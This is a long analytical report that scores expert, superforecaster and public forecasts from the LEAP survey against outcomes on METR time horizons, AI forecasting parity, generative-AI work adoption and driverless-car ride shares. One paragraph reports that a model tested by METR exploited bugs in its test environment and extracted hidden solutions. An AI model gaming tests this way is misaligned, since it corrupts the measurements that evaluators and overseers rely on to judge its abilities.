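The public's median forecast of 3 hours is already too low, though only by six minutes so far. The experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 could still be almost exactly right, but they also look too low, because AI made most of the gain expected for the year within three weeks of the survey's launch. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, considers himself on track.

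The forecasts were close to the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, that trend gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the experts' median. Doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours. The typical respondent seems to have expected the older, slower pace to return, and Todd had also given that outcome too much weight a year earlier.

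People who work on these measurements have been surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". When the researcher made them, the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time, and the trend since 2019 suggested that by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours at the same rate. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May.

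Newer time-horizon estimates have not settled much. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

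More broadly, METR is running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours for it had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

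The eight-hour question depends on METR being able to measure the milestone. Task length was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so AI would reach eight hours in about October 2026 if that length doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. Both dates are well before the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037, and somewhat before the superforecasters' 2028. But Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model that can do eight-hour tasks 80% of the time will do 40-hour tasks half the time, and METR's collection has very few tasks that long. The question might then resolve late because there are too few tests rather than because progress is slow.

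A more basic objection is that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. LEAP's respondents were forecasting METR's figure, so this doesn't change who was closer, but someone who forecast too low a figure may still have had a sound view of how useful AI would be in an office.

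### When AI would match superforecasters

In the fifth wave of LEAP, published in February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be a 41% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one FRI measured. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

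The milestone was for AI to beat the superforecasters, so parity doesn't meet it. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that the two are equal, and FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Any of the three predicted dates could therefore still be right, though the public's 2033 looks late.

Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits its superforecasters, had disputed the meaning of the milestone before AI got this close. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to defend them, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* takes its objections from LEAP respondents. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so FRI has to estimate how difficult each set was. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick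 access to figures helps more than judgment. FRI also tests new systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck.

When many systems are compared with superforecasters, one can rank above them by luck. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than superforecasters and each has an independent 10% chance of ranking above them, the chance that at least one does is 88%. In practice, systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together, which makes the problem smaller. FRI acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

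Shortly after the February report, Good Judgment said superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. This was its strongest evidence that superforecasters were ahead of AI, but by July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions. FRI considers this result significant because such questions often require judgment about one-off events.

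However, forecasters on these questions are told the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that, as of August, no forecaster had beaten this price after correcting for the number of forecasters ForecastBench had tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, but both could have done so by staying near the price. If they did, their similar scores are weak evidence about their judgment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

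Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that it could easily be due to chance. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. This test avoids the problem of relying on old human forecasts, and it also suggests rough parity.

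An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such contests as closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks it is close.

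These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because AI has only matched human forecasters on a mixture of subjects. AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these questions, and experts there still think it trails the top superforecasters. LEAP's questions about what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress are also conditional.

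## How fast generative AI was expected to spread, and how fast it did

In 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public forecast 10%. The latest measured share, for the second quarter of 2026, is 6.3%. The public's forecast will be closer if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but the experts' will be closer if it keeps growing at its average percentage rate since late 2024.

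AI has already passed both groups' FrontierMath forecasts for 2030, but either of these adoption forecasts could still be right. Adoption forecasts are also harder to score than benchmark forecasts, because surveys measure adoption in very different ways.

### Ways of counting adoption

A survey of AI use can count people who have ever used it, people who used it last week, firms that use it or hours of work it assists. The table combines US figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* and the news site TechInformed. Tom's Hardware reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, and TechInformed reports a Federal Reserve staff note.

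| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | TechInformed |
| Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, March 2026 | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Employees who use AI at work at some point in the year, February 2026 | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work last week, spring 2026 | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
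| Employees who use AI at work daily or weekly, February 2026 | 28% | Tom's Hardware |
| Firms that use AI, end of 2025 | 18% | TechInformed |
| Work hours that generative AI assists, spring 2026 | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Work hours that generative AI saves, spring 2026 | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

Half of American employees use AI at work, but AI assists only one work hour in 16.

The share of hours is so much lower because most people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the week. If weekly users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assists roughly 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. It saves them about two hours. The Census Bureau's survey gives similar results. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates,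 which may be too high. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The two weekly figures in the table differ partly because one survey question covers what people did last week and the other covers how often they use AI. Someone who tried a chatbot once last week counts as a user on the first question but perhaps not on the second. Daily use is rarer. In autumn 2025, 12% of employed adults told Gallup they used AI every day in their jobs, according to the Utah news outlet KSL.

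Surveys also disagree about how fast use is growing. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites one estimate that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025. Another research team found a rise from about 30% to 36% over a similar period. A forecast of an eight-point rise would be too low or too high depending on which survey was used to score it.

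AI use has spread across occupations without becoming routine in most of them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Use is even less common at the task level, where fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

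### What firms report

The Census Bureau also asks firms about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have said no. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in firms' business functions, and about 18% said they used it. By July 2026, the figure had risen to about 22%.

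The new wording can make AI adoption appear to have surged when it didn't. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated adoption from the old question, weighting firms by number of employees. The estimate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and the magazine called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". A month later, the share of firms using AI was 17% under the new question, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which described generative AI's spread as very fast by historical standards. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the old question would probably have given a figure below 11% if The Economist had counted every firm equally. Most of the apparent jump must therefore come from the change of question.

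The change in the Census survey's question also affects firms' forecasts of their own AI use. The survey asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and it used a broader question to measure the outcomes of forecasts made from about May to October 2025. This weakens what should be an excellent test, since firms should know their own plans and the same survey later records what firms did. Suppose that 12% of firms said in September 2025 that they would be using AI six months later, and 18% said in March 2026 that they were. Firms would seem to have badly underestimated their own adoption, even though much of the difference came from the broader question.

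Expectations recorded since November 2025 avoid this problem and can be compared with a clear baseline. A prediction of no change made that November would have been about four points too low by the following July. Even an accurate total would not show that individual firms had predicted well, because their errors could cancel out. This would happen if 5% of firms planned to start using AI but didn't, and another 5% started without having planned to.

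It is also unclear when a firm should count as a user. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that in a May 2026 survey of businesses in and around Missouri and Arkansas, 34% said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and 25% said they were testing them. A firm that expects to be testing AI in six months may or may not say it expects to use it.

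Firm size explains some of the gap between the 18% of firms that use AI and the 78% of the labour force that works at firms that have adopted it. If a factory with 500 employees uses AI and nine shops with five employees each do not, 10% of the firms have adopted it, but 92% of the workers are at a firm that has.

However, firm size can't explain the whole gap. The Federal Reserve reports that only about 30% of firms with more than 250 employees said in the Census survey that they used AI. Giving large firms more weight would therefore raise the Census figure towards 30%, not 78%. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed mostly large firms too, and 88% said they had used AI in at least one business function. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. TechInformed lists several possible reasons, including that executives and workers know different things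 and that people want to sound modern.

### The work-hours forecast and its starting value

LEAP's question about work hours depends on a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents report their use in bands, so Bick, Blandin and Deming take the midpoint of a lower and an upper bound in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. A worker who reports one to three hours, for example, would add one hour to the lower bound and three to the upper. FRI plans to settle the question using the average of the range in a future version of the study or a similar one.

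The economists have revised their estimate for 2024 more than once.

| Version of the study | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.5% to 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Version described to LEAP respondents | 1.3% to 5.4% | 3.35% |
| Later version | 1.6% to 6.6% | 4.1% |

The first range appears in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. The wording that Murphy and colleagues reproduce shows that FRI mixed two versions, giving respondents a range of 1.3% to 5.4% but telling them its average was 2.0%. An attentive respondent could have started from the midpoint, 3.35%, while someone who read only the stated average would have started from 2%. This may explain some of the disagreement between forecasters.

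Even the corrected midpoint is uncertain, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6% that is wider than the increase since 2024. The trend should be more reliable than the level, as long as the economists keep calculating the figure the same way.

### The forecast for the end of 2025

The median expert's low, middle and high estimates for the end of 2025 were 2.5%, 4% and 6%, and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. The study's figure for August 2025 was 5.7%, according to the certification company AI CERTs, and the share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The end-of-2025 figure was therefore probably about 6%, at the top of the experts' range.

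Much of this error arose because respondents didn't know how high the share already was. FRI published the forecasts in November 2025, so respondents were forecasting only a few months ahead, and the August figure was already above their median for December.

If the outcome was 6%, the experts did better than a forecast of no change. Their three estimates score about 1.9 on LEAP's quantile score, where lower is better. A no-change forecast scores 6 if all three estimates are FRI's starting value of 2%, and about 2.9 if they are the corrected value of 4.1%.

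The experts predicted too low a level, but whether they expected too little growth or too much depends on how you measure it. Their forecast implied a doubling, from 2% to 4%, while the true share grew by only about half, from 4.1% to 6%. In percentage points, the predicted and actual increases were almost the same. Starting from the correct 4.1%, an expert who added two points would have predicted 6.1%, close to the true figure, while one who doubled it would have predicted 8.2%. Nobody knows which the experts would have done, so the result doesn't show that they generally underestimate adoption.

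### Who is closer for 2030

Growth could matter more for the 2030 forecasts, so the next table extends the latest figure of 6.3% to the end of 2030 in four ways.

| Assumed growth from spring 2026 | Share at the end of 2030 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same points per year as since August 2025 | 10% | Public (10%) |
| Same percentage rate as since August 2025 | 12% | Public (10%) |
| Same points per year as since November 2024 | 13% | Public (10%) |
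| Same percentage rate as since November 2024 | 23% | Experts (18%) |

Three of the four favour the public, but the two that start in August 2025 rest on a rise of only 0.6 points, which could easily be survey noise. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining people have less use for them. It is hard to tell from seven quarters of data which stage the United States is in.

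For the end of 2027, the same four methods give estimates between 7.6% and 9.9%. The median expert forecast was 8%, which looks good. The experts' forecast for 2030 requires the share to rise another ten percentage points in the following three years, much faster than it has risen so far.

Forecasts varied within both groups. A quarter of the public forecast 5% or less for 2030, which is below the current share. Another quarter forecast at least 23%, more than the median expert did. The low forecasts could still prove correct, because use can fall, unlike a record score on a benchmark.

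Panellists with high forecasts expected AI to be built into software that people already use, such as email, calendars and documents, so workers wouldn't have to seek it out. They also expected competition to force slow firms to adapt, and thought that people who had relied on AI at university would keep using it at work. Some cited a 2023 estimate that language models and software built on them could speed up about half of all job tasks. The estimate covers what is possible and gives no date, and so far very few tasks have come close to universal use of AI.

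People who made low forecasts thought that organisations change slowly, as defenders of gradual diffusion argue, and that bartenders and plumbers have little need for generative AI. The spread of AI across most occupations suggests that it is useful in more jobs than they assumed. But they were right that being able to use AI for a task is very different from using it routinely.

One panellist pointed out that it is unclear how the measure should count work that AI speeds up. If AI helps a lawyer write a five-hour brief in 30 minutes, that could count as five hours of AI-assisted work or as half an hour. If it counts as half an hour, better AI could lower the share. If AI takes over a job completely, no worker is left to report any hours. A share of 10% in 2030 could therefore mean either that AI had disappointed people or that it had become so fast that they spent little time using it.

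### Other dated predictions

Few predictions about the spread of generative AI give both a level and a date. One exception was Dario Amodei's forecast, as recalled by a LEAP panellist, that AI would do 90% of coding in the United States "within six months". The panellist called it "a fantastic dud", but that is one person's opinion, not a measurement, and the figure for all work hours can't show whether a forecast about coding was right. Another panellist quoted a 2025 McKinsey report in which 92% of companies planned to increase their investment in AI over the next three years. That plan has a date but doesn't specify how much more people would use AI. In the same report, only 1% of leaders described their companies as mature in deploying it.

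LEAP also asked what share of American adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2027. The median expert expected 10%, up from 6%. For 2040, the public forecast 20% and the experts 30%. As with work hours, the public expected use to grow, but by less than the experts did.

General use of generative AI has grown quickly. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it, ten points more than a year earlier. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, because adoption would pass 100% by about 2030. The share of work hours spent using generative AI has much more room to grow, which is one reason forecasters can disagree about it so widely.

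### Errors on adoption and capability

At the first deadline, LEAP's experts made similar errors on adoption and capability. Since then, the two have moved apart.

| | Experts' range for end of 2025 | Result | Experts' median for end of 2027 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 23% to 41% | 40% | 55% | 94% |
| Work hours that AI assists | 2.5% to 6% | About 6% | 8% | 6.3% |

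Both results for 2025 were near the top of the experts' range. By September 2026, the FrontierMath score was far above what they had expected for the end of 2027, while the share of work hours was roughly in line with their forecast. The experts' errors on adoption have been much smaller, and the faulty starting value makes it unclear whether those forecasts were too high or too low. Amodei's coding forecast was too high if the panellist's verdict is right.

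Adoption usually lags behind capability, which may explain part of the difference. If better models eventually lead people to use AI for more of their work, the experts' 18% could still prove too low.

If the share ends up near 10%, experts will have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its share of work hours, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion would suggest. The public will have forecast adoption more accurately than the experts, but its FrontierMath forecasts were lower than theirs and less accurate.

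## Driverless car forecasts by industry, experts and the public

Adoption forecasts for driverless cars go back further than those for generative AI, and more of their deadlines have passed. Between 2015 and 2018, Tesla, Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Alphabet's Waymo forecast large driverless fleets or fully autonomous cars by the early 2020s. None met its target. Waymo has grown quickly since 2024 and now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, but that is about 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

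In 2025, FRI asked the LEAP panel what that share would be in 2027 and 2030. The superforecasters' predictions look closest for 2027, but the experts' could still be closest for 2030.

### Four milestones that forecasts confuse

People use "driverless" for several achievements that may come decades apart.

| Milestone | First reached in the United States |
|---|---|
| A car drives itself in a mapped area with nobody at the wheel | By 2017, near Phoenix |
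| Anyone can pay to ride in such a car | 2020, near Phoenix |
| A privately owned car drives itself anywhere a person could | Not yet |
| Driverless cars provide most trips | Not yet |

The engineering body SAE calls a car Level 4 if it needs no human driver under certain conditions, such as within one city in good weather. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be Level 5. LEAP's question counts trips in cars at Level 4 or above, so Waymo's taxis qualify.

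The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that it originally meant a family car that took its owner wherever they asked. Today most people mean a taxi without a driver. A forecaster who predicted the first kind of car in 2015 can therefore point to the second kind and claim that the forecast was right but slightly early.

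### What companies promised

| Company and date | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume driverless vehicle in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed; Ford's driverless venture closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars give most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| GM Cruise, November 2017 | Commercial driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Paid rides began in 2022; GM closed Cruise in 2024 |
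| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for about a million trips a day | Early 2020s | Missed; about 71,000 trips a day in 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |

GM and Ford were roughly right about when a company would run a paid driverless service. Waymo opened one near Phoenix in 2020, between their two deadlines. But GM and Ford were wrong about when they would run their own, and about how big the services would be.

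The worst errors were about scale. Even Waymo, the most successful of these companies, provides about one-fourteenth of the daily trips it had in mind in 2018. Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021. In November 2026, Lyft's finance chief said driverless cars would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully because of hardware, regulation, operational problems and a public backlash against AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

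Outside analysts shared some of the early optimism. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says early forecasts expected mass adoption in the 2020s, but it projects a more gradual path. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles*, from the same project, expects robotaxis "in large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. That forecast gives a date and a range of cities, but people could argue over how many cars count as "large numbers".

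Forecasting platforms asked narrower questions, and on these the optimists did better. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018) lists questions that Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran with Good Judgment. One question, opened in November 2017, was whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. It resolved as yes in March 2018. Waymo didn't open rides without a safety driver to the general public near Phoenix until October 2020, so whoever resolved the question seems to have accepted something more limited.

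In an earlier set, three of four questions about autonomous vehicles resolved in favour of rapid progress. The fourth asked whether Google would announce public testing before 2017. According to Wharton, the announcement came on 25 April 2017, less than four months late. Another of the challenge's questions asked whether GM would test an autonomous vehicle in New York City by April 2018, but it did not. Most of these questions were about tests and announcements, which a company can arrange within months. Building a large fleet takes much longer, so a forecaster who did well on the platform could still have believed Lyft's forecast.

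### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score it every year until 2050. He was responding to what he saw as hype, including the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, as Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. (In Pew's 2024 survey, experts were still nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer of those jobs.)

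In most of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen no earlier than a given year. The dates below come from his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction for the United States | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | San Francisco in 2022; Phoenix's suburbs in 2020 |
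| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | Not before 2025 | 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities by November 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major city | Not before 2032 | 2022, if remote help is allowed |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | None so far |

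A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, since even "not before 2100" would count as correct for four of these five milestones until each one happened. Only the last prediction also has a latest date, which Brooks says is "in grave danger" because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has thought about the idea.

His dates for the first taxi service and the spread to ten cities were right to within about a year, at a time when companies were promising huge fleets by the early 2020s. For these two milestones, he was a better guide than any company in the table above.

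Brooks's forecast for taxis that can pick people up and drop them off where they like looks much worse. Waymo has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, and its cars in Los Angeles cover about 210 square miles. By most people's standards, Brooks was about ten years too pessimistic.

Brooks disputes that these cars are truly driverless. He says that customer agents answer Waymo passengers' calls, remote staff tell a car how to proceed when its software can't work it out, and gig workers fix small problems such as a door left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions, so Waymo temporarily suspended its service there.

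In a Hacker News discussion that calvinfo posted as *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader rejected this defence and accused Brooks of "rules lawyering". The reader noted that Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and Zoox's about 28,000. But a car can ask for advice without disengaging its self-driving system, so these figures don't measure how often it needs help.

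Brooks also applies his standard unevenly. In his mid-2026 review, he agreed to count services with remote help towards his prediction about 50 cities. This doesn't affect the result, because Waymo is far from 50 cities even if they count. If he made the same allowance for his 2032 prediction, that prediction would be wrong.

He declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo couldn't go from ten cities in 2026 to 50 in 2027. Waymo had 15 by November 2026, five more than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple that number in a year. The count is slightly unfair to Waymo, since some of the 100 biggest cities are suburbs of others, as Mesa and Chandler are of Phoenix.

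### Rides, cities and fleets in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the commercial blog New Market Pitch, says Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week and more than 20 cities by the end of the year.

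Waymo has also expanded quickly to new areas. It served four metropolitan areas in May 2025, when Good Judgment Open asked people to forecast the number for the end of 2027 (*In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One, the commercial ride-hailing*, 2025). By 3 November 2026, it operated in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

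These counts depend on what each source treats as one city. After Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put it at 13 metropolitan areas. Herger adds that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. The four million monthly trips in his title would equal about 920,000 a week, but the title is phrased as a question, and Waymo has not confirmed the figure.

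Waymo has also had setbacks. It withdrew its cars from freeways after a series of incidents. Brooks dates the withdrawal to May 2026, while FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* dates it to November. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although most were minor and the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023.

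Its American rivals are much smaller. In mid-2026, Brooks described Zoox, which Amazon owns, as "still not really available to the public". He said that Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or following in another car. Brooks is a severe critic of Tesla. If he was right, Tesla had not reached even the first milestone as a regular service, more than ten years after it promised complete autonomy within two years.

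Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is the largest operator in China. It runs without drivers in 30 cities worldwide and its cars have driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, according to ITHome's *百度 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 13.95 亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026). Those figures may be unreliable because they come from an AI-written summary of Baidu's results that gives the company's cloud revenue as 8.2 trillion yuan, whereas Baidu (2026) reports 8.2 billion. Kilometres also can't be converted into paid rides without knowing how long the rides were and how far the cars drove empty.

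Tesla promised a million robotaxis for 2020. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have that many by 2035.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In the first survey wave, in mid-2025, FRI told panellists that driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The table gives the median respondent's low, middle and high estimates, as Murphy and colleagues report them. The last row shows the share if it doubled every year.

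| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.3%, 7%, 15% | 8%, 20%, 35% |
| Superforecasters | 1%, 2%, 4.2% | 4%, 8%, 20% |
| Public | 2%, 5%, 8.6% | 5%, 12%, 20% |
| Doubling every year | 2.2% | 17.3% |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, used this doubling rule for his own forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies have to build cars and satisfy regulators in city after city. He suspected that experts gave higher forecasts for 2027 because they assumed driverless cars would spread as fast as AI improved.

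The experts' median forecast for 2027 requires the share to grow 26-fold in three years, almost tripling every year. Their forecast for 2030 then implies growth of only about 42% a year. The public's forecasts also imply a burst of growth followed by a slowdown. Superforecasters expected the share to roughly double each year until 2027, which is close to Waymo's previous growth rate.

Nobody publishes the current share, but ride counts allow a rough estimate. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024. If that was 0.27% of the market, Americans took about 56 million ride-hailing trips a week. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo's share would be 0.9%, and at its target of a million it would be 1.8%. Both figures would be a little lower if the market has grown since 2024, and a little higher if rivals' rides were included.

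On the same assumptions, Waymo and its rivals would need about 1.1 million rides a week in 2027 to match the superforecasters' median, 2.8 million for the public's and 3.9 million for the experts'. The experts' figure is nearly eight times the 500,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in 2026.

If the share keeps doubling and reaches 2.2% in 2027, superforecasters will score about 0.9 on LEAP's quantile score, the public 3.1 and experts 5.7 (lower is better). Superforecasters would probably still have the best score if Waymo reached its target of a million rides by the end of 2026 and doubled again the next year. The share would then be 3.6%, slightly closer to the public's median than to the superforecasters', but the superforecasters' narrower range would make up for this.

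The forecasts for 2030 are much harder to judge. Doubling every year would give 17.3%, closest to the experts' 20%. But Mayland points out that an accident could bring a regulatory backlash and a year without growth. One such year would cut the 2030 figure to 8.6%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. The experts could therefore be nearly right about 2030 even if they are badly wrong about 2027, but the superforecasters could also be right about both years.

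The forecasts differed partly because panellists disagreed about Tesla. One panellist with a high forecast extrapolated Waymo's planned fleet growth to 1.4% of trips in January 2028 and 18% three years later, then raised the forecast, arguing that Tesla could deploy five times as many cars because it already had the factories. Other panellists thought it very unlikely that ordinary Teslas would leave the factory ready to work as taxis, and so far they have been right.

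FRI may also struggle to settle the question. The question's starting value covers only Waymo, which reports its rides fairly openly, and Mayland wondered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would do the same. In November 2026, Lyft declined to say how large its Waymo fleet in Nashville was or how busy the cars were.

### Dislike, doubt and foresight

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to the Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, and 16% somewhat comfortable. The survey measured comfort rather than expectations, so it can't show whether the public foresaw the delays of the past decade.

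LEAP's public sample did give a share and a date. The median member of the public expected driverless cars' share of trips to grow more than 40-fold between late 2024 and 2030, and gave higher figures than the median superforecaster for both years, so the public's answers don't look like simple dislike. FRI's volunteers are probably keener on technology than Pew's panel, but a large market can also exist alongside widespread discomfort. Ride-hailing companies could reach a 12% or even a 20% share by serving only the 23% of adults who told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable.

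Few Americans have firsthand experience of driverless cars. The 5% who told Pew they had taken a driverless ride are probably concentrated in a few places. In a larger survey by the TBD National Center, a transport research group at the University of Texas, riders were most common in the West, where most of the services are, and among people aged 25 to 44 and those with at least a master's degree. About 10% of men and 4% of women said they had ridden in an autonomous vehicle.

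The public's forecasts for 2027 may prove more accurate than the experts', but perhaps only because the public gave lower numbers on most of LEAP's questions. The evidence of foresight is stronger for superforecasters, because their forecast for 2027 was close to the existing trend and at least one of them explained why he expected growth to follow it.

Some doubters did not foresee the growth since 2024. In January of that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise had stopped after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, but Waymo carried on, and within about two and a half years it was giving at least ten times as many rides as in May 2024.

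One of LEAP's more pessimistic panellists argued that Waymo had to tailor its cars to each region, down to single junctions, so the service would grow steadily rather than exponentially. Others thought ice and snow would hold it back. Since then, Waymo has almost quadrupled its number of cities, opened in snowy Denver and introduced a car better equipped for extreme weather. A quarter of superforecasters gave a central estimate of 1% or less for 2027, and Waymo may already have passed that.

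Other doubts have held up better. Several panellists wrote that driverless cars had always seemed closer than they were, and about 99% of American ride-hailing trips still have a human driver. A sceptic would have been right to say in 2018 that the companies would miss their deadlines but wrong to say in 2024 that the technology had failed, and the first forecast gave readers no sign that the second would be wrong.

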